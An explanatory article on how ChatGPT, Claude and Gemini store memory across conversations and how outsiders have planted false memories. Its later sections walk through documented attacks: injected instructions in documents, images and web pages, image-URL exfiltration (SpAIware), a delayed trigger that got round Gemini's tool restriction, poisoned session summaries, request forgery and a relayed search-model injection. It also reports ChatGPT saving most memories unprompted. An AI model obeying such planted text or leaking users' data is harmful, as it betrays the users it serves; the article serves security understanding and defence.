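# How memory across conversations changes the risks of AI assistants

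## What does it mean for an assistant to remember across conversations?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on a large language model, a system that predicts what text should come next. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Today all three can carry information into later conversations, so a user who mentions in March that she teaches chemistry can ask in June for a lesson plan and get one for chemistry. Developers call this feature memory. It saves people from repeating themselves, but anything stored in it, true or false, can also shape answers long after the original conversation.

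A *session* here means one conversation with an assistant. Each session starts with an empty context, apart from what the system inserts. *Cross-session memory* is information that the system stores from one session and makes available to the model in later ones.

### The model keeps nothing

A language model doesn't learn from the people who talk to it, at least not while they are talking, though the word "memory" suggests that it does. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about these systems for years, compares a language model to a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation and keeps nothing. Each time the user sends a message, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far plus the new message. This text is called the *context*. It has a maximum length, which developers count in tokens of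 roughly three quarters of a word each, and when a conversation exceeds that length, the model no longer receives the beginning. A new chat starts without any of the text from earlier ones.

Programmers who build on Claude have to send the full conversation history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, and they can write the earlier replies in that history themselves. So even when a model seems to recall what it said a minute ago, the recollection comes from text that another program supplied. Anthropic is testing an option in which its servers store the conversation between requests, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the option doesn't change what the model itself retains.

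Training is a separate process. It produces the model's file of numbers, which then stays fixed, sometimes for months or years, while many servers run identical copies. Companies may use conversations to train later models. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* confirms that the company may do this with conversations from personal accounts unless the user switches the setting off. This raises its own privacy questions, but it isn't how an assistant comes to know that someone teaches chemistry.

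The assistant instead has more text to read. In February 2024 Willison got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions and found a new tool named "bio", which he described in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. (A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, which the surrounding software then carries out.) Anything the model sent to "bio" would appear in the context of future conversations. The model therefore reads a note about the user rather than recalling them, much as a locum doctor reads a chart. Unless the system also supplies the old conversation, the model has nothing to check the note against.

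### Write, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistant memory, put the whole process into two lines. The first describes the session in which the system stores something:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory bank, which holds everything the system has stored about this user so far. The user's input is U = (q, d), where q is what the user asks and d is any extra material the user attaches or links to, such as a web page or a PDF. W is the memory writer, which takes the input and the existing bank and returns new entries, or none. The sign ∪ means set union, so M' is the old bank with the new entries added. This update is called the *memory write*.

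The second line describes a later session:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input. R is the *retrieval* mechanism, which selects entries from M' based on U'. G is the language model, which *uses* those entries together with U' to generate the response y.

For example, suppose the bank M holds one entry, "user lives in Leeds". The user pastes in a recipe for beef chilli (d) and asks for a version without meat, adding that she is vegetarian (q). W returns one new entry, "user is vegetarian", so M' holds two. When the session ends, the recipe, the question and the answer drop out of the context. Three weeks later, she opens a new session and asks for a week of dinners (U') without mentioning meat. R selects the dietary entry, the system places it in the context beside her request, and G produces a plan (y) with no meat in it.

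Any of the three steps can fail by itself. The writer may never record the remark, retrieval may miss the entry, or the model may receive the entry and still suggest chicken. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about a new version of ChatGPT's memory, describes testing whether a vegetarian user who asks for meal suggestions gets vegetarian ones. Memories can also affect more than the wording of a reply. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may include a dietary preference in the query it sends to a web search for restaurants. An assistant that can handle files or send email can also act on a remembered preference when it does those tasks.

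Pulipaka and colleagues test three designs for R. The first turns the request and every entry into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and fetches the few entries nearest to the request. The second has a separate model pick out the relevant entries. The third and simplest puts every entry into every session. Either of the first two would probably leave the vegetarian note out of a conversation about spreadsheet formulas, while the third would always include it.

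Union can only add to memory, whereas real systems also rewrite and delete. OpenAI, for example, describes a memory that puts a trip to Singapore into the past tense once July is over. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, uses a looser formula, in which the previous memory and the record of the session produce the new memory through any mix of operations. That record includes what the assistant read during the session. The same is true in our notation, where the document d is part of U, and U is an input to W. In the vegetarian example, the writer can therefore use the pasted recipe as well as the user's own words, though this does no harm there.

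### What the system stores, and which program writes it

A *saved memory* is a single note the assistant stores about the user, usually in a list that the user can edit. *History-derived memory* is a profile or summary that the system builds from past chats without being asked to. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives dietary preferences as an example of saved memory. Its example of history-derived memory is a user who once said she liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

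The same fact can be stored as a saved memory or derived from chat history. A saved memory records the vegetarian's preference as one line in a list, while history-derived memory might contain half a sentence about her cooking, inferred from a dozen recipe chats in which she never used the word "vegetarian". Saved notes tend to stay as they are and can go out of date, and in ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes saved from it. Derived information changes as the system revises it, and it is harder to inspect. Users can read a list of twenty notes, but the summary ChatGPT shows them may omit details that the memory can still draw on.

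Assistants also differ in which program writes the memories. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, distinguishes writing "in the hot path" from writing "in the background". In the hot path, the model itself decides during the conversation to record something. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works this way: Claude sends requests to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's application carries out each request and stores the result. The new entry is available immediately, and the application can tell the user about it right away. The drawback is that the model has to manage its notes while answering the question.

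In the background arrangement, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. This doesn't slow the chat down, and it lets each program handle one job. But Pulipaka and colleagues point out a security drawback in Mem0, a memory manager of this type. By the time the background process runs, the system has already taken in any hostile text in the conversation, so a defence cannot intervene during the conversation.

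Models usually write the saved memories and background programs usually write the profiles, but a background program can also produce discrete notes.

### Instructions from strangers

A recipe or a web page is only text, but it can be hostile because a language model receives its instructions as text too. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes how applications join the developer's instructions and outside material into a single prompt. The model enforces no boundary between them. It predicts the next token from the whole prompt, so it may follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*.

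In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules and approve a refund. In *indirect prompt injection*, the instructions are in content that the assistant reads, and it follows them as if the user had given them. In David C's example, a job candidate who never uses the recruiter's software hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, objects to using it for the direct form, which he calls jailbreaking. The indirect form matters more for memory because its victim is usually the user.

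In a February 2026 post on memory poisoning, Microsoft describes web links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. This technique fits neither category very well, because a stranger wrote the prompt but it arrives as q, the part of the input that is supposed to be the user's own.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers learned to fix it by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never have an equivalent fix, because they don't separate the two internally.

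Attackers often want an assistant to give them private data. *Exfiltration* means sending a user's private data to an outsider, and it requires an *outbound channel*, which is any route by which the assistant can send data out. Email is an obvious channel, but loading an image can also work as one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how. A web address can carry information as well as a destination. Suppose a malicious page induces the assistant to load an image from the attacker's server, with the user's home address added to the end of the image's web address. When the assistant requests the image, the server logs the full web address, and the attacker reads the log. The user may see nothing unusual in the chat window.

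As a countermeasure, OpenAI lets ChatGPT load a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address in public. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user first. This protects against leaks through the address itself, but OpenAI says it doesn't make the page's contents trustworthy.

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel in one assistant. Personal details stored in memory are private data, and the system brings them even into sessions where the user has said nothing private.

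### After the session ends

Ordinarily an injection on a web page has one session to work in. It may do plenty of damage there, but when the user closes the chat the page leaves the context, and the next session begins without it. (A hostile email is a partial exception, since it stays in the inbox and the assistant may read it again.)

Memory offers a way around that limit. Suppose the chilli recipe had contained a hidden line telling the assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of stock cube. W takes d as an input, so the false preference could enter the bank alongside the true one. *Memory poisoning* means causing an assistant to store false facts or instructions that the user did not intend, and the resulting entry is a *planted memory*. Pulipaka and colleagues give a similar example about drinks, and a more harmful one in which the planted memory is that the user always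 wants exported files uploaded to an outside address. The leak would then happen in a later session, when the original document is no longer present, so one exposure could affect many conversations.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, showed in a toy system that an injection could survive a reset through stored memory. This was before the big assistants had memory. The researchers built a small chat application around GPT-4, with a simple store for notes. An injection caused the model to save part of the attack in the store. After a reset, the model behaved normally until a user asked a question that required reading the store, which brought the injection back.

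More recent work uses stronger language. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes memory as turning a transient attack into a durable compromise. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) says that malicious text in outside documents affects the assistant only when it is retrieved again, while malicious text in the assistant's long-term memory is guaranteed to be reactivated. That guarantee holds only if the system puts every entry into every session. Many systems include only selected entries, and the model may not act on an entry even when it is in the context.

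A planted memory does harm only if it is stored, retrieved, and then used by the model. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if each succeeded half the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed one time in eight on any given later request. But an entry that stays in memory gets another chance with every new session, whereas an ordinary injection normally ends with its session. The two formulas alone therefore can't show what changes when a session can write to memory, and answering that takes experiments.

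## How do ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember?

Results from experiments on an assistant's memory apply to the version the researchers tested, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all changed their systems substantially since first releasing them. In 2025, Claude took a day to add a fact to its memory, but it now does so during the chat. ChatGPT, which used to take notes on conversations, can now also draw on the user's email.

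### ChatGPT: from notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small share of ChatGPT's free and paying users. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) gives the example of a user who mentions an avocado allergy, which the chatbot might remember indefinitely.

The test version saved notes with the "bio" tool that Willison found, and those notes appeared in a part of later prompts called the "model set context". The tool's instructions didn't require the model to record where information came from, so a remark by the user and a line from a pasted web page could become the same kind of note.

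Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish but doesn't ask ChatGPT to remember it. When she later wants a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

OpenAI says it launched saved memories in April 2024. By 5 September, it had extended them to the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. After feedback from the test, it had also added a "Memory updated" notice, which appeared in the chat when ChatGPT saved something and linked to the full list of notes.

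OpenAI described the limits of these notes two years later. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as the word "remember", so it forgot most of what it hadn't written down. The notes also went out of date.

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI added history-derived memory, which let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out, which implies that the feature was on for everyone else. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June 2025, which covered recent conversations and gave only short-term continuity.

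OpenAI calls the process behind the April 2025 change *dreaming*. It runs in the background and draws on many conversations to summarize what currently seems useful to know about the user. For about a year it supplemented the list of saved notes, because OpenAI didn't consider it good enough to use alone.

In June 2026 a new version of dreaming became ChatGPT's main memory system, first for Plus and Pro users in the United States. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve it to free users by a factor of about five and planned to extend it to them within weeks. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the old list, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

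Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can use past chats and saved memories, but also custom instructions (standing guidance that the user types into the settings), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page on Google apps, eligible information from a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive may help personalise ChatGPT when memory is on. Other people write most of what is in an inbox, so this is a large change from a tool that took notes on what the user said in a chat.

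ChatGPT looks for personal context in this material when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of it for every reply. It may then show a "Sources" item under the reply that lists, for example, an old chat or an email, though the list may be incomplete. For dreaming, OpenAI's help page describes this item and the memory summary, but doesn't describe an equivalent of the "Memory updated" notice. That notice let users of the old system learn about a memory when ChatGPT saved it. With dreaming, users may first learn about a memory when it affects an answer, unless they read the summary.

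### Who starts a ChatGPT memory?

OpenAI has often described saved memories as things the user asked for. One of its help pages defines them as details you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, though its main memory page says that ChatGPT may also save useful context on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories are saved in each of these ways.

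Researchers studied the records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. These users had obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and then donated it. When ChatGPT stores something with its "bio" tool, the record includes a confirmation that the "model set context" has been updated. The researchers searched for these confirmations, then traced each one back to the note the model had sent to the tool and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 users. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, about one message in eleven led to an entry.

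Next, the researchers checked those messages for requests to save a memory, using words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". Only 84 of the 2,050 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, and these requests came from 25 people. ChatGPT initiated the other 96% itself.

Keyword matching is a rough method. It could have counted questions about saving money as requests because they contain the word "save". It may also have missed requests in Italian or German, since the keywords listed in the paper are all in English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the true share were five times higher, ChatGPT would still have started four out of five entries.

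Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined a larger set of 12,112 saved memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. It also found that few memories, 0.6%, showed signs of an explicit request. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass. I wouldn't read much into the gap between 4% and 0.6%, since the methods and the users both differ.

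Both counts cover saved memories only, the kind that dates from 2024. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) collected the full dataset behind the 2,050 entries between July 2025 and January 2026, and describe it in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which appears to use the same pool of donations as Garimella, gives February 2026 as the collection date. So neither count includes the system that OpenAI launched in June 2026. The first version of dreaming was already running for some users by then, but it didn't write through the "bio" tool, and Dash and colleagues didn't count what it produced. Including those memories would presumably raise ChatGPT's share further, because dreaming doesn't need a request from the user.

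Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each memory entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, which leaves 9% with weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess but not something the user had said. The paper also reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's context. This figure is less informative because it measures how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's conversations or in earlier entries, and common words will often match by chance.

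Some poorly rated entries had another explanation. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o marked this entry as unsupported, but the researchers hadn't shown it the uploaded files, and the name was probably in the file. In the previous section's notation, the attached material d seems to have reached the memory writer W without an attacker. The file was presumably the user's own CV, but nothing in the example suggests that ChatGPT would have treated someone else's file differently.

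GPT-4o labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. The labels for personal data are approximate, since they matched human annotators' labels 74% of the time. About half of the entries recorded something psychological, usually a wish or a goal. 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless users asked.

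Outsiders can also predict fairly easily what ChatGPT is likely to save. Dash and colleagues gave freely available models ten examples of real entries, or trained them on about 87, and then had them predict what ChatGPT would save from other messages. Two of the researchers compared a sample of the predictions with the real entries and rated more than three quarters as very similar.

### Claude: from search to topic files

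Anthropic started in August 2025 by letting Claude search a user's old chats. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, an Anthropic spokesperson says this was not persistent memory. Claude would build no profile of the user and would search only when the user told it to. This arrangement has no memory writer. The old chats serve as the memory bank, and retrieval is a search that the user can see in the conversation. Search is still available to paying users alongside the newer memory, and is now on by default.

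Automatic memory followed a month later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported its launch for the Team and Enterprise plans on 11 September. The system condensed a user's chats into a single summary, which the user could read and edit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the system updated this summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new chat outside a project (a workspace for chats and files on one subject). Each project had a separate memory. In its launch post, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, Anthropic called memory fully optional and told users to enable it in settings.

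According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Max subscribers got memory on 23 October 2025, Pro subscribers over the following two weeks, and free users on 2 March 2026.

On 10 July 2026, Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to individual entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Before then, a deadline that a user mentioned on Monday morning might not reach a new chat until Tuesday, unless the user told Claude to update its memory, but now the deadline is available in the next conversation. Claude can save things without being asked, and users can also tell it to remember something.

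On 25 August Anthropic connected the same memory to Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer jobs such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. The announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes the memory as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can open, correct or delete. What Claude learns in either chat or Cowork is available in both. Cowork uses memory only when it runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's own computer. Claude Duet, an app for a more proactive version of Claude that Anthropic began previewing in October, reads from and adds to the same memory.

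Because chat and Cowork share one memory, a user who has explained in chat how her team defines its metrics needn't explain it again when Cowork builds the quarterly slides. But a Cowork task may involve reading a lot of material that the user didn't write. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude separates what the user wants from what is in those documents when it updates a topic file.

Anthropic has also made project memories less separate. In 2025 it presented separate project memories as a safety guardrail that kept confidential discussions apart from general work. Its help page still described each project's memory as separate in August 2026, but the page had changed by November. A chat inside a project now uses the user's general memory as well as the project's own, and Claude can refer to a project's memory in chats outside it. A user who wants the old separation has to turn off a setting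 on the project's page. The change is convenient for someone whose projects overlap, but a false entry from one project can now turn up in unrelated work.

In November 2026 Anthropic began letting some American subscribers link bank and investment accounts to Claude. Once Claude has used those accounts in a chat, it is designed to save nothing from that chat to memory. Anthropic did this for privacy, but it shows that a developer can make memory depend on what data a chat has used. A similar rule could apply to chats in which the assistant has read an untrusted web page, although it would also discard many useful memories.

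In September 2025, Claude's memory was off until the user enabled it. By August 2026 it was on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. It is also on by default for each member of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, while members of older organisations have to turn it on themselves. Even with memory on, Claude by default doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If the user switches on a separate setting to allow this, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on these subjects. The help page describes no such notice for ordinary entries, only the list of topics in settings.

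### Gemini: from saved facts to the whole account

Gemini's early memory was a feature called Saved Info, which kept facts and preferences that users chose to store one by one. Google later let Gemini recall past chats, at first for paying subscribers.

In August 2025 Google made Gemini's recall of past conversations a general feature. *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn from those conversations. Its examples show Gemini using memory without being told to. In one, a user who has discussed the powers of comic-book characters asks for a birthday party theme, and Gemini suggests one based on a favourite character. According to 9to5Google (2025), a settings page named "Personal context" replaced the Saved Info page, though users could still save facts by hand.

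The feature was first available only on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in selected countries, and 9to5Google reported that the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland would have to wait some weeks. In Canada, only paying subscribers had it until 2026, when Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* announced that it was coming to all users there, again on by default. These posts describe what users will notice, but not which program picks out the details or when, so it isn't clear whether Gemini's memory works more like the "bio" tool or more like dreaming.

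Google has been more open about the next system, Personal Intelligence, which it launched in the United States on 14 January 2026 as a test version for subscribers. It connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing the car's number plate. Gemini found the number in a photograph and used Gmail to identify which version of the car the family owned.

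A user's emails and photos often exceed even a million-token context window by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). Google's solution is "context packing", in which the system searches the user's data, selects and condenses what it finds, and places the result in the model's context before Gemini writes an answer. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, for example, Gemini looks for the trip in recent emails and for past restaurant bookings that indicate what the user likes. It may also use saved places, photos, past Gemini chats and YouTube history.

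Gemini's Personal Intelligence doesn't fit the earlier formula neatly. In ChatGPT's original system, W wrote notes and R retrieved them. In Gemini's, much of the memory bank is the user's Google account, and Gemini can retrieve an email without having written a note about it, so the email's sender has in effect done the writing. As an innocent example, Venkatachary says Gemini might conclude from a single receipt that a user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

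App connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to link. Gemini is meant to show which connected source it used in an answer. If it doesn't, users can ask.

Keeping track of what Gemini remembered used to be difficult, as Ellis (2026) notes in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on 10 November 2026 that Google was adding a page where people can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. The page is officially for adults in the US with a paid plan, but Android Authority, which published the report, also found it working in a browser on a free account outside the US. In some countries, Google had memory on by default for more than a year before it offered this page.

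Users can also move memories between different companies' assistants. Claude can import them, and MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) reported in September that Gemini can too. If a user moves all their memories across, any false entries may well go with them.

### The systems compared

The table shows the main systems as they stood in late 2026, together with ChatGPT's older saved memories, which some people still use.

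| System | Who writes | When | From which sources | Is the user told? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | The model, through the "bio" tool | During the chat | The conversation, apparently including uploaded files | "Memory updated" notice, added in 2024; editable list | On, with an opt-out |
| ChatGPT dreaming | A background process | Across many chats | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files, connected apps such as Gmail | Summary page; sources under some replies | Apparently on for personal accounts; off in regulated workspaces |
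| Claude topic files | Claude | During the chat or task | Chats, Cowork tasks on Anthropic's servers, Duet | List of topics; a notice for each sensitive entry | On for personal plans; varies for organisations; sensitive topics off |
| Gemini past chats | Google doesn't specify | Google doesn't specify | Past chats | Memory summary since November 2026, for some users | On |
| Gemini Personal Intelligence | Often nobody, since Gemini searches the originals | When the user asks something | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search, past chats | Gemini tries to name its sources | Off until the user connects apps |

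OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT began with notes that the model wrote during the chat, and now relies mainly on a background process. Claude began with a background summary and now writes during the chat. OpenAI wanted memories that stay up to date and don't depend on a cue from the user, while Anthropic emphasised that changes from one conversation should be available in the next. Neither arrangement is clearly safer. A background process can compare several conversations before selecting what to keep, but it can't show the user each new entry immediately.

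If the vegetarian from the previous section only mentioned in passing that she had stopped eating meat, the "bio" tool might save a line at once and show her the notice, or it might miss the remark because she never said "remember". Dreaming could pick it up later from that chat and several others about cooking. Claude could add it to a topic file before the chat ends, if it treats her diet as an everyday preference. Anthropic counts a gluten allergy as a sensitive topic, so the line between the two isn't obvious. With Personal Intelligence, Gemini might infer her diet from the restaurant bookings in her Gmail, even if she never mentioned it. But it might also find an old steakhouse receipt and wrongly conclude that she eats meat.

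How an attacker could plant a false preference depends on the system. With the "bio" tool or Claude's topic files, the attacker's text has to enter a session, for instance in a document that the user asks the assistant to summarise. Where Gmail is connected to ChatGPT's memory or to Personal Intelligence, sending the user an email may be enough.

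## How have outsiders planted memories in real assistants?

By May 2024, soon after ChatGPT's saved memories became available, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found three ways to plant false ones. Over the next two years, he and several security companies also planted memories in Gemini, Claude and a chatbot built with Amazon's tools. These demonstrations had no real victims. They showed that an attack was possible on a particular version of an assistant, but few showed how often it would work. Most of the evidence that outsiders have tried this on the public comes from Microsoft, which found ordinary businesses doing it to promote themselves.

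### Three routes into ChatGPT

Rehberger described his first attacks in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024), a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. In each attack, the user asks ChatGPT to look at something that contains instructions to save certain things with the "bio" tool.

The first route was a connected document, as ChatGPT had just become able to open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. When Rehberger referred to a Google Doc in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point in it as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. He found he could plant dozens of entries at once, and a simple injection could also delete everything ChatGPT had stored.

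The second route was an image. Rehberger uploaded a picture containing instructions and asked ChatGPT to analyse it, and ChatGPT wrote the memories.

Rehberger found it harder to plant memories through browsing. ChatGPT fetched his web page but wouldn't use the memory tool. His tests ruled out a fixed rule by OpenAI that disabled tools once outside material had entered the chat. The resistance seemed to come from a language model's judgement, and he found two ways past it. One was a page with instructions to create an image and then remember something, which worked at least two or three times. The other was a page that set up a trigger for the user to set off in a later message, which worked only occasionally.

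In all three cases, the user's main protection was the "Memory updated" notice above the reply.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. That view has some merit, because nobody had broken into anything. The model had permission to use the tool and used it badly. But a stranger had changed data in a user's account without the user's agreement, and in most software that counts as a security flaw, whatever the cause. Rehberger objected on these grounds and also asked why OpenAI seemed to have protected browsing but not images or connected documents.

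### SpAIware

The memories planted in the first demonstrations were mostly silly. A month later, Rehberger reported to OpenAI an attack that leaked a user's conversations. He published the attack in September 2024 as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

It combined a planted memory with an older weakness. In April 2023 Rehberger had reported that ChatGPT could leak data by loading images. OpenAI responded that December with a check called url_safe, which decides whether ChatGPT may display a link or image. But the check ran in the app on the user's device, and only the web app had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 were vulnerable too.

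The attack on the Mac app began when the user asked ChatGPT to read a document or web page that the attacker had prepared. Its text caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory to load an image from the attacker's server with each later reply and to add the latest messages to the image's address.

Because ChatGPT put saved memories into every new session, it kept following the instruction after the user closed that chat. The attacker's server received everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered, in that chat and all later ones. The image was invisible, so the chat window looked normal. Rehberger added that such a memory could in principle also make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from the attacker's server.

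SpAIware shows that, with memory, the parts of Willison's lethal trifecta no longer have to be present in the same session. The untrusted page appeared in the first session and the private data in later ones. A user who never discussed anything private in the same chat as an untrusted page would still have lost data.

In July 2024 Rehberger's injection stopped working, and he found another that worked. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September with version 1.2024.247, and he presented the attack at a conference on 20 September.

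The fix applied the image check, url_safe, to the Mac app. This closed the outbound channel, although Rehberger noted that url_safe still let small amounts of data through. Closing the channel first made sense because it quickly protected users from the worst outcome. But websites and documents could still write memories, and a planted memory can do harm without sending anything out, for example by recommending a fraudulent investment adviser.

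### Gemini and the delayed trigger

Gemini had stronger protection when Rehberger tested it in autumn 2024. It generally didn't use sensitive tools while processing outside material, and this restriction seemed to apply to the tool that saved memories. He got around it by getting the user to approve the save unknowingly, as he explains in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025).

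The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document make Gemini include in the summary a conditional request to save certain facts about the user if the user replies with a common word such as "yes". They also make Gemini end by asking whether the user wants to know more about Einstein. When the user says yes, Gemini is answering the user rather than reading a document, and it treats the conditional request as the user's wish. In Rehberger's test, Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When he then asked how old he was, Gemini relied on the planted memory.

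A careful user could have spotted the attack, because the summary on the screen included the conditional request and Gemini displayed a notice with a link when it saved something. But few people read every line of a long summary.

Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying trick. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but left open whether the product team would fix it. The likelihood rating is reasonable, since the victim has to upload a malicious document and then keep chatting. Rehberger disputed the impact rating because false information could affect many later answers the victim receives.

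Google had responded to an earlier attack much as OpenAI responded to SpAIware. Techzine reports that Google restricted Gemini's ability to display links, which blocked the known way of getting data out, but took no further steps against the injection or the delayed trigger.

In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Gemini, showed that the trigger could come from someone the user had never dealt with. The researchers put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events, and when the user later said "thanks", it opened a window in a smart home or switched on a boiler. The study also lists the poisoning of Gemini's long-term memory as a threat, but relies on an earlier blog demonstration as evidence. It did not test whether an invitation could plant a memory. If one could, the attacker would need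 only the victim's email address and suitable calendar settings.

### Three other ways in

Rehberger had to get a model to call a memory tool, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a system in which a background process writes the memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes the attack on a travel-booking chatbot that Unit 42 built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that make their own assistants. At the end of each session, a language model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock adds the summary to the instructions for later sessions for up to 365 days.

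In the demonstration, the attacker persuaded the user to give the chatbot a link to a guide to American national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the summariser treated the attacker's text as part of its instructions. The chatbot behaved normally during that session because the hidden text had nothing to do with the user's question, but the summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. When the user returned several days later to book a flight, the chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server by writing them into a web address and opening it.

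The target was easy because Unit 42 had left Bedrock's optional protections off, and Unit 42 says the attack doesn't reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on a filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's protections can stop this attack. But the experiment shows that a user can watch a session closely and see nothing wrong, because the planted memory is saved after the session ends. ChatGPT's dreaming also works in the background, but Unit 42 didn't test it.

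In the same month LayerX, a company that sells browser security, described a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without prompt injection. When someone is logged in to ChatGPT, their browser holds a cookie that proves it. LayerX's malicious page made the browser send ChatGPT's servers a request to store a memory. The browser attached the cookie automatically, so the servers treated the request as the user's own. Programmers call this cross-site request forgery. It is an old kind of website flaw and, unlike prompt injection, has standard remedies.

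In LayerX's example, the victim later asks ChatGPT for code. Because of the planted memory, ChatGPT writes a script with an added line that downloads a program from the attacker's server. The victim would still have to run the script, although LayerX describes the flaw as letting attackers "execute remote code". ChatGPT also added a warning, but it was easy to miss. Memory is tied to the account rather than the device, so a memory planted by a click at home could affect the code someone writes at work.

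LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, which protects users but prevents others from checking the claim. Its post doesn't mention a fix. The post also says that users of Atlas, OpenAI's browser, are "up to 90% more vulnerable", but that figure comes from a separate phishing test, in which Atlas let through 97 of 103 malicious web pages while Chrome and Edge each stopped about half. It doesn't measure how often the attack on memory works.

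Tenable, another security company, found a way through a barrier that OpenAI had built around browsing. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) explains that ChatGPT often uses a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. A malicious page can take over SearchGPT but can't steal the user's memories or conversation from it, because SearchGPT has no access to them.

However, ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answer as part of the conversation. Tenable left a malicious comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. The comment made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them as though they were part of its own earlier reply. ChatGPT then saved a memory that the user wanted every response to include private information.

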